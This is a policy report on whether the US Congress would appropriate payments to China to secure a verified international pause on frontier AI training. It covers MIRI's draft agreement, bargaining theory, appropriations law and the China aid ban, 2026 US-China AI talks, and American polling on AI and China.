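# Whether Congress and Other Legislatures Would Pay Strategic Rivals to Join an AI Pause

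## Why a pause agreement might include payments to a rival

An AI pause is an agreed, verified halt or limit on training AI systems more capable than today's best ones. Its supporters fear that companies will otherwise build systems nobody can control, and some think such systems could cause human extinction. Most work on the strongest systems, known as frontier AI, takes place in the United States and China, so a pause would need both countries to take part.

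The US government treats China as a strategic rival, meaning a military and economic competitor, and China may not want to pause AI development just because the United States wants it to. The United States could offer a side payment, which is something of value given to a state so that it will accept an agreement it would otherwise refuse. The payment could be cash from the budget, but it could also be sanctions relief, the release of frozen assets, a grant through an international fund or a trade concession. Congress controls American public money and can obstruct several of the other forms, so it might block a deal that both presidents support.

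### What each country would give up

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a detailed draft of a pause agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its limits are based on the computation used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but neither for smaller ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no country that joined could train a new model on that scale.

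The agreement would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Both countries would outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) or that makes cheating easier to hide. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

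Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement the United States would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up its technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still prefer an agreement to a race, and they argue that an American pause alone would achieve little because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

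China's losses are harder to estimate because they depend on what Beijing expects to happen without a deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead and notes that the signatories' incentives may be sensitive to the size of that gap. If Beijing expects to close the gap, a pause would take away its chance to catch up or take the lead, while the United States would keep its better existing models. Beijing would lose much less, and might even welcome a pause, if it expected to fall further behind.

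Evidence supports both expectations. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blog post on the bilateral AI talks, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as putting the best American model only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a public ranking. With that lead, the American model would win about 55% of direct comparisons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees a wider gap in hardware. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says China is building its own chip supply chain and is "probably many years behind". Under the MIRI draft, monitors would track China's chip output too, so China would be accepting limits on an investment it is still making.

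Lost growth is another reason a pause agreement might include payments. Finke assumes that the signatories expect unrestricted AI to cause a large, sustained rise in economic growth. China's income per head is far below America's, so its leaders could reasonably say that forgone growth hurts them more.

Payments might also help keep a rival in the agreement after it joins. Finke considers a pessimistic case in which no signatory can switch off another's AI development by technical means. The great powers would then face only minor material consequences for breaking the agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Payments that end if a rival stops complying would give it another material reason to comply.

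### What the pause proposals offer

The published proposals contain little about inducements. Scher and colleagues write that the strategic interests of the United States and China "must be accommodated", and they suggest that benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage other states to take part. If those are not enough, they point to economic sanctions. In that passage, they give no figures for the benefits and do not say who would pay for them.

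A later post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, on countries that stay outside the agreement, lists more "carrots". Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Lower-income countries would get technical assistance, and wealthier members would help cover their costs. The coalition would also fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, partly to make it more expensive for an outside state to hire them. For countries that already own many advanced chips, the team expects trade and technology from the leading members to be a major incentive.

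The team expects the United States and China to join early as founders and to carry much of the monitoring work while it is most expensive, which makes China a donor rather than a recipient. The plan covers hesitant small countries and hesitant countries with a lot of chips, but it has no separate provision for a hesitant China, although the whole structure depends on China's membership. The post also doesn't identify a source of money for the incentives it does describe. It mentions no fund, no amount and no legislature that would have to approve the American share.

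An earlier paper from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), examines how governments could locate each other's chips and check what those chips are doing. It places benefit sharing, enforcement and scientific collaboration outside its scope. It also assumes "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers. That assumption is reasonable for a study of inspections and tamper-proof hardware, but it rules out the problem of a legislature that refuses to pay. The 2025 draft concedes that the political will for the agreement it proposes does not yet exist.

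### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Robert Putnam set out the standard account of this problem in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A negotiator bargains at two tables, one with the foreign government and the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called the set of all agreements that could gain that consent a "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap, and sometimes they don't, even though both countries would be better off with an agreement.

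For a side payment the idea fits on one line. Let P be the payment and L the rival's loss from pausing. S is the rival's own gain in safety. G is the payer's gain from the pause, after subtracting what the payer itself loses by pausing, and C is the largest payment its legislature will tolerate. A deal then requires:

L − S ≤ P ≤ min(G, C)

The payment must be large enough that joining the pause doesn't leave the rival worse off. The payer can offer no more than the pause is worth to it or than its politics will allow, whichever is lower.

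In a hypothetical example, with figures in billions of dollars a year, pausing costs the rival 100 and gives it safety benefits worth 70, so it needs a payment of at least 30 to agree. The payer gains 80 from the pause. Any payment between 30 and 80 leaves both countries better off, and their joint gain is 50 whatever the amount, since the payment only moves money from one to the other. But if the payer's legislature will accept no more than 10, the offer falls 20 short of the rival's minimum, and the two countries lose the joint gain of 50.

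A legislative ceiling on payments can help the payer. If the legislature would approve no more than 35, the negotiator could truthfully tell the rival that anything higher would fail at home. The price would then settle between the rival's minimum of 30 and the ceiling of 35, when it might otherwise have gone as high as 80. Putnam took this point from the economist Thomas Schelling. The ceiling helps only if it is above the rival's minimum.

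The line leaves out two complications. First, C depends on the form of the payment. Legislators who would reject 10 in cash might let a president suspend sanctions worth more than that to the rival, because no money leaves the Treasury and perhaps because they never have to vote for it. Second, a concession's cost to the payer can differ from its value to the rival. A tariff cut worth 30 to the rival might cost the payer only 8, which is under a ceiling of 10.

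The other complication is that nobody can measure L, S or G, because they are beliefs about a technology that does not exist yet. A rival that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate its losses and play down its fear of AI, and the payer's legislators will know this.

### Should China be paid at all?

People can disagree about a payment to China while agreeing on most of the facts, because they put different values into that inequality.

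The case for paying applies to a rival that expects to lose more by stopping (L) than it would gain (S). A government may expect this even if it believes that advanced AI is dangerous, particularly if it thinks it is about to catch up. More warnings will not change its mind if it has already taken the danger into account. The MIRI team accepts this reasoning for other countries with large stocks of chips, and there is no obvious reason it would not apply to China too. The argument's weakness is that outsiders cannot tell whether a government would join only if paid or would join anyway.

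Others think shared danger is reason enough to join. Scher and colleagues expect states to sign once they understand the risks better, with benefits and sanctions as supplements. In Finke's comparison with nuclear weapons, governments that believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk agreed to international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive. He assumes that signatories to an AI agreement would feel similarly, and notes that leading AI figures from both countries have signed a statement to that effect. In the example above, raising the rival's safety gain from 70 to 95 cuts its minimum payment from 30 to 5, which the legislature would allow, and if the rival became alarmed enough, the minimum would fall to zero.

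That argument is persuasive for states that have already decided to negotiate, as Finke's have, but it is doubtful that they would. The nuclear comparison also partly undercuts the argument, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on incentives as well as fear, promising members without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology.

The third position is that paying is wrong because it strengthens an adversary. No senior official seems to have had to argue this about an AI pause, since nobody has proposed such a payment. Bessent came closest in November 2026, when he said that American labs must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using. For someone who holds that view, G is small or negative because the pause itself gives up the lead that protects the country, and any payment makes the deal worse.

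Even someone who wants a pause can object to the money. Aid is fungible, so funds given for one purpose free the recipient's own money for another, such as its military. Suppose that every dollar paid to the rival does a further two dollars of harm to the payer's security. In the example, the most the payer could sensibly offer falls from 80 to about 27, below the rival's minimum of 30, so the deal fails on its merits, whatever the legislature thinks. At one dollar of harm per dollar paid, the limit would be 40 and the deal would survive. Much of the argument therefore depends on how much harm the money does, which depends heavily on the form it takes, and cash is about the worst form.

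It is also unclear what the payer would be buying. In March 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose questions appear in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, asked what condition would end a US-China pause, who would decide that the parties had met it, and what would happen if they disagreed. He also asked whether the two governments would have to control capital and revoke researchers' passports to stop the work moving elsewhere. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for resuming development. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and suggests a notice period of four months. Legislators who approve funding annually would surely ask what they would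 get back if China gave notice partway through the year.

### The US-China talks on AI in 2026

The two governments talk about AI, though not about pausing it. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

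Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The dialogue, which the White House prefers to call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, is due to meet next in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Huxiu's blogger links the channel to a CNN report from the same month. CNN reported that an AI-written intelligence report in the spring contained a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and that US forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst caught the mistake. Neither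 government has confirmed the link.

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, keep the technology under human control and set up the incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of these steps involves slowing AI development, and the trade site ChinaTechNews, in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to do so.

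Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement than Bessent did, but it reads like a news digest. It is also unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue held a separate session that month. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the next round as set for November and gave no results.

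At Shenzhen, President Trump sounded less willing than Xi to accept limits on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump had already said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi gave up nothing by making his statement, which falls far short of an offer to stop training. Still, the two leaders' positions suggest that Beijing's price is not the only obstacle to a pause, since the United States, the likely payer, is not currently asking for one.

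Money is not reported to be part of the AI agenda between the US and China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel among the results of the September summit. Separately, it lists a plan for each country to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, a longer trade truce and Chinese purchases of American coal. Nothing listed ties a commercial benefit to China's conduct in AI. According to Huxiu, US trade representative Jamieson Greer also kept controls on chip exports off the agenda.

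Bessent and He lead the talks on both trade and AI, so a government that wanted to trade economic concessions for limits on AI would not need a new forum. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the truce's extension and the tariff cuts still to be settled.

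## The laws and votes between the US Treasury and a rival government

Suppose Trump and Xi agreed in Miami to an AI pause, and the US had to pay the Chinese government $10 billion from its budget. That would equal about a fifth of the bill the House passed in July to fund the State Department and most foreign aid in fiscal 2027, which totals $47.3 billion, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026). The bill's military grant to Israel, one of America's closest partners, is $3.3 billion, about a third of what China would get.

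The table follows the money from the agreement to the transfer, and assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

| Step | Votes needed | Who can stop it | Can the president skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, as a treaty | 67 senators | 34 senators | Yes, by choosing another form |
| Agreement, approved by an ordinary law | 218 representatives; 60 senators to end debate, then a majority | A House majority or 41 senators | Yes, if his existing powers cover what he promises |
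| Agreement, signed by the president alone | None | Nobody in advance | Not applicable |
| Authorization | As for any law | A House majority or 41 senators | Rarely, but Congress can fold it into the appropriation |
| Appropriation | As for any law | A House majority or 41 senators | No |
| Notification of committees | None | Committee leaders, by custom | Not lawfully, though it has happened |
| Certification | None | The official who must certify | Only if the law includes a waiver |
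| Disbursement | None | The president, or the official who approves the payment | Not applicable |

These thresholds favour whichever side does not need a new law. A payment from the budget needs a new law, so 41 senators can block it. If the president already had the power to pay, opponents would have to pass a bill forbidding it, which he would veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators or 146 representatives could save the deal. This is a large part of the appeal of sanctions relief and other concessions that a president can make under existing powers.

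### The form of the agreement

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but most modern US international agreements are not treaties. A president can instead ask Congress to approve a deal as an ordinary law, which lawyers call a congressional-executive agreement. The president can also sign an executive agreement on his own authority and report it to Congress afterwards.

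A pause might leave the president less choice than usual. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 forbids commitments to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or a further law. Whether a limit on training AI models counts as a limit on armaments is untested, but opponents would surely argue that it does. The president would probably also need Congress because the MIRI draft would have the United States outlaw some private research, and signing an executive agreement does not by itself create a criminal offence for American companies.

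None of the three forms releases money. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and the House takes no part in approving a treaty. In 1796, after the Senate had approved the Jay Treaty with Britain, the House spent weeks debating whether to pay for it and agreed by only 51 votes to 48.

A treaty is the hardest route for a paid pause, since it needs the votes of 67 senators and then the same spending law as any other deal. It would also give China little extra security, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. One law that approved the pause, set its domestic rules and funded the payment would make more sense, although opponents could block all three by defeating a single bill.

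### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization permits a programme and sets its terms, while an appropriation provides the money. The main authorization for foreign aid, the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, bars aid under that act to communist countries and names China among them, but the president can exempt a country by reporting to Congress that doing so is important to the national interest.

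For a payment to China, the vote to appropriate the money would matter more than a specific authorization. Congress has not passed a comprehensive foreign aid authorization since 1985, and its yearly spending laws routinely waive the need for one.

July's House debate on the State Department bill suggests what a payment to China would face. The bill passed 217 to 209, and would have failed on a tie if four supporters had switched sides. Party leaders had already postponed the vote by a month and attached unrelated voter ID legislation to get the bill to the floor. Members then voted on amendments to cut off funding for Israel (rejected 104–314), Jordan (6–421) and the United Nations (136–291). A $10 billion line for China would attract the same kind of amendment, and members would have to vote publicly against that amendment to keep the payment.

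Leaders could avoid that spectacle by putting the payment in one of the huge packages that Congress often passes close to a deadline. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 Enacted Legislation* shows that Congress enacted the 2026 State Department bill together with the defence, health, education and transport bills. A member who disliked one clause had to accept it or vote against the whole package. But a package could also protect a ban on paying China, because the president cannot veto a single clause. He would have to accept the ban or risk a government shutdown.

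The Senate can also pass some budget measures by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. A $10 billion transfer on its own might qualify. But reconciliation excludes provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental, so clauses that set conditions or lifted existing bans might not survive. Any senator could challenge them, and keeping them would take 60 votes.

### The ban on funding Beijing

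The current ban on aid to the Chinese government, section 7043(g)(1) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7006* (2026), provides that "none of the funds appropriated by this Act may be made available for assistance" to the "Government of the People's Republic of China or the Chinese Communist Party".

The House passed H.R. 7006 in January 2026. The Foundation for Middle East Peace's summary, *FINAL*, describes it as in effect the version the House and Senate had already negotiated. Congress then enacted the State Department portion as part of a larger bill, H.R. 7148, which the president signed on 3 February, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026). The enacted clause should therefore match the one quoted here.

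The China clause covers every account in the State Department act, with no exceptions and no provision for a certification or waiver. The same act is less strict with several other governments that Congress distrusts. It withholds half of the aid to Nigeria's central government until the secretary of state certifies that that government is acting against violence, and it lets the secretary waive one of the bans on aid to the Palestinian Authority on national security grounds. The act also sets aside at least $400 million for a "Countering PRC Influence Fund", so Congress would be voting to give Beijing 25 times what it currently spends through that fund.

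The ban covers only "assistance" funded under "this" Act, meaning the State Department act. It does not cover money that Congress appropriates for defence or energy, or in a separate emergency law. Lawyers could also argue that a payment for verified compliance is not assistance, because it looks more like a purchase than aid. Even then, the president would have no money for the payment, because officials may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, and no existing account is for buying an AI pause.

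The ban formally applied to fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Congress had not passed a new State Department spending act by then, and the government is running on a stopgap, Public Law 119-103. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) indicates that it expires on 11 December. Stopgaps normally keep the previous year's restrictions in force. The one for early fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025), continued spending "under the authority and conditions provided in such Acts", meaning the previous year's spending acts. Stopgaps also usually forbid agencies to start new activities, so a first payment to China would need a special exception even without the ban.

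The fiscal 2027 House bill, H.R. 8595, keeps the ban. Representative Mario Diaz-Balart, who chairs the subcommittee that wrote it, said in debate that it prohibits funds for China and its Communist Party and stops other countries from using American money to repay debts to China. He also cited a ban on development-bank lending to China, which he called "something that we shouldn't have to do" (*National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027*, Congressional Record, 2026).

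That bill is not law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 16 November, and its chair, Susan Collins, said it "counters the People's Republic of China's expanding influence". If the two chambers do not agree on a text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

### Setting aside other laws

A law to pay China would probably need the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which directs officials and courts to apply a clause even where another statute conflicts with it. Congress uses the phrase fairly often. In text passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, it lets the government fund stabilization work in Syria and covers at least $10 million to nongovernmental organizations for Tibetan communities inside China.

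The phrase is this broad because several laws restrict such payments. The yearly ban and the communist-country rule are the obvious ones, but the Foreign Assistance Act also restricts aid to governments that commit gross human rights violations. Another law restricts some aid to governments with the worst records on human trafficking, a group that has included China. Congress could waive each law by name, but a list might miss one. It would still be sensible to name at least the yearly ban, because an act that both permits and forbids the same payment could prompt a lawsuit.

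The phrase does not remove requirements in the same provision, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement to the 2026 act, *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*. If Congress approved a payment to China on condition that inspectors could enter data centres, the president could not use the phrase to pay without the inspections. A later Congress could also restore the ban in the next spending law.

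It also needs the same votes as the rest of the bill, and it would be easy to attack. Opponents could truthfully say that their colleagues were voting to set aside American human rights law in order to pay the Chinese government.

### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment shows how long a yearly ban can last. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, put it into a spending law in April 2011 to stop NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China. Congress has kept renewing it since Wolf left in January 2015. The Senate's fiscal 2026 bill again limited NASA's work with China, according to DaylightGov's *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies*, and Congress funded NASA for that year through *Public Law 119–74* (2026).

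The restriction survives partly because keeping it takes little effort. The text is already in last year's law, and anyone who wants to remove it must persuade both chambers while appearing to do China a favour. A ban on paying China would be just as easy to keep.

The amendment later gained an exception. NASA can go ahead with an activity if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of passing sensitive technology to China and will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let researchers it funds apply to study Moon rocks collected by a Chinese spacecraft, a much smaller step than transferring $10 billion.

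An early dispute over the amendment is more relevant to a pause. In May 2011 the White House science office met Chinese officials despite the ban. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not use a spending law to control the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. A president could use the Justice Department's argument to negotiate a pause with China over Congress's objections, but not to pay for one, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over public money.

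### From appropriation to payment

After Congress passes an appropriation, the State Department must still notify the appropriations committees before it commits the money. The ONE Campaign's *Summary of FY26 NSRP Appropriations Congressional Requirements* lists a notice period of at least 15 days for many accounts. Committee leaders sometimes respond with a "hold", a request that the department wait until it has answered their questions. Holds are a custom with no legal force, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one of its chambers or committees a veto over executive decisions. Departments usually respect holds anyway because they need the same committees' support the following year.

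A determined president can skip the notice. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The GAO found that the Pentagon had spent money illegally, but nobody was punished. The Pentagon had the money to move five prisoners, but a president who skipped the notice for a $10 billion payment would still need to find the money.

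Certification would probably be harder for a China payment. Congress would want the president to certify that China had stopped prohibited training runs, admitted inspectors and declared its chips. Congress can also tighten such conditions. The 2026 act withheld half of the Nigerian government's aid until certification, and in July the House approved a change that would withhold all of it, using a voice vote so that no member had to record a position.

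The 2026 act requires reports on aid to Gaza every 90 days, including an assessment of whether terrorist groups have diverted it. A similar requirement for a China payment would give opponents four chances a year to argue that Beijing was cheating. A secretary of state with ambiguous intelligence might refuse to certify, even if the president wanted to pay.

The last step is mostly clerical, but an official must certify that the payment is lawful before the Treasury sends the money, and that official can be personally liable if it is not. This is a practical reason to include the "notwithstanding" clause, since a cautious official will not want to rely on a clever argument that the payment is not "assistance".

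### What a president could pay alone

A president can redirect some money, but far too little. Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act lets him set aside most aid restrictions when he considers it important to American security. The limit is $50 million a year for any one country, unless that country is a victim of active aggression. At that rate, paying $10 billion would take 200 years. He can also move money between aid accounts, within percentage limits and after notifying Congress.

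The State Department's most flexible account is the America First Opportunity Fund, which Democrats call a slush fund. It received $850 million in fiscal 2026, judging by figures in Roll Call. The administration asked for $5 billion for 2027, and the House approved $1.5 billion. Even $5 billion would have covered only half of the payment, and the ban on funding China applies to this account too.

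The Treasury has one large pool of money outside the yearly spending laws, the Exchange Stabilization Fund. In 1995 Congress would not support President Clinton's plan for $40 billion in loan guarantees to Mexico, so he lent up to $20 billion from the fund instead. The Trump administration used the fund in 2025 for a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina. Both countries were short of dollars, but China holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so a loan would be worth little to it. The Judgment Fund, a permanent account for settling legal claims, has paid a rival before, but only to settle an existing claim.

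The president has much more power to withhold money than to find it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him withhold money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers his request to cancel the appropriation. If Congress does not agree, he must release the funds. The act also limits Senate debate on these requests, so a cancellation can pass by a simple majority. Congress used this procedure in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion, most of it foreign aid, by votes of 51–48 in the Senate and 216–213 in the House.

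A month later Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion of aid. He sent this request so late in the fiscal year that the funds would expire before the 45 days were over. The GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal, and a federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended that order for about $4 billion. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that aid groups could not sue to enforce the 1974 act. The decision was provisional and did not settle whether pocket rescissions are lawful, but the money expired four days later.

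The dispute continued in the July 2026 debate recorded in the Congressional Record. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had rescinded $13 billion for humanitarian and development programmes. Representative Grace Meng said the administration had cancelled over 80 percent of foreign aid programmes.

Appropriators have tried to make pocket rescissions harder to repeat. The Senate Appropriations Committee's statement directs the State Department to tell appropriators its plans for any funds at least 60 days before those funds expire, which is earlier than the usual window for a pocket rescission. It also requires quarterly reports on money left over from terminated grants and contracts. Appropriators would learn of a delay sooner, but these directions do not force the president to spend the money.

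### The promise as Beijing would see it

A promise of yearly payments would therefore look weak to China. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on appropriating the money but only 51 to cancel it, and a president might withhold it without a vote. A foreign government would be unwise to rely on a US court to release its payments if American aid groups could not get one to release their grants.

Suppose that the United States promised the $10 billion in five yearly instalments of $2 billion. China is sure of the first. It thinks each later instalment has an 80 percent chance of arriving if the one before it did, and expects the payments to stop for good after the first failure. The expected total, in billions of dollars, is:

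2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 6.7

To make the promise worth $10 billion to China, the United States would have to offer about $14.9 billion, which would be even harder to get through Congress. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and Beijing might choose a lower figure.

Even friendly governments have waited years for American money. In September 2010 the United States signed an agreement to extend its aid to Palau, a Pacific island state that lets Washington keep other countries' armed forces out. Congress provided smaller yearly sums in the meantime but did not fully fund the agreement until March 2018.

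Yearly funding can be reliable when the recipient is popular. In 2016 the United States promised Israel $38 billion over ten years, subject to appropriations. The 2026 act requires the government to pay Israel's $3.3 billion military grant within 30 days of the act becoming law, and the July vote against ending Israel's aid was three to one. That aid is secure more because of Israel's support in Congress than because of the wording of the promise, and China has no comparable support.

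Congress could strengthen a promise to China by funding several years at once. In 2024 it committed about $7.1 billion over 20 years to Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, mostly as mandatory spending that needs no new vote each year. This is the closest precedent for a durable payment in return for strategic restraint, although many members of Congress supported it because they wanted to keep China out of the Pacific. A similar law for Beijing would have to pass only once, but a later Congress could repeal it, and a president could refuse to certify that China was complying.

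Paying the full $10 billion at the start would shift the risk from China to the United States, which would have no instalments left to withhold if China broke the agreement. Legislators who already distrust Beijing would be unlikely to accept that. Small payments, yearly votes and strict certification are the terms most likely to satisfy Congress, but they also make the money least valuable to China.

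## What voters and members of Congress say about China, foreign aid and an AI pause

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. Most also regard China as unfriendly or an enemy, and a majority initially believe the United States spends too much on foreign aid. No pollster appears to have asked about paying China to pause AI development. The closest evidence comes from separate polls on these subjects and from experiments on other kinds of international payment.

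### Support for slowing AI

AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

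Fewer people want a complete stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave Americans four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference for slowing over stopping.

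Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. But when the alternative to a temporary ban was no rules at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules.

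The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

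The kind of AI pause MIRI proposes is closest to the ban that 21% of likely voters chose. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that Congress has not passed the mandatory standards either, so it may be more realistic to compare a pause with no rules than with standards. But a member of Congress who voted for standards and against a pause would be voting as most of these voters prefer.

Few voters would punish that member anyway. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI became more prominent in the autumn campaign, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

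### How mentioning China changes the answer

Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them.

Other polls were less encouraging. In an undated Public First survey, 43% of Americans preferred staying at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative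 polling group founded by Newt Gingrich, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after participants considered the threat of China taking the lead.

All of these questions describe the United States slowing down while China carries on. A verified pause would stop both countries, so it should be easier to support, but the difference is hard to explain. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which the opponent of a pause keeps attacking a unilateral one, even though the supporter keeps proposing a mutual one. Many politicians argue as the opponent does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law review article, traces how American officials and AI companies argue that safety rules would help China.

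Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. Thirty-six percent thought China was more advanced in AI, and 12% thought the United States was. Someone who believes China is ahead may see a paid pause as giving Beijing money to keep its lead. That argument would probably reduce support for a paid pause most among Republicans, since 54% of them said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 34% of Democrats.

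The America's New Majority Project poll also found that 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. Inspections are supposed to make trust unnecessary, but supporters of a deal would have to persuade people who expect China to cheat that inspections would work. A payment raises the stakes because the United States could lose its money as well as its lead in AI.

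One finding does help the case for paying. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority, across party lines, supported slowing China's AI development. An agreement that shut down China's largest training runs would do that more directly than any existing American policy. Supporters would do better to describe the deal as paying China to stop than as paying it to cooperate, though voters would still have to accept that American companies would stop too.

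### What Americans think of China

Hostility to China is common among Americans but not very strong. In YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens on 18–22 May, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy and 22% called it friendly or an ally. But 35% wanted a closer relationship with China, and only 15% wanted a more distant one. Nearly half thought trade with China made the United States better off, while 13% thought it made the country worse off.

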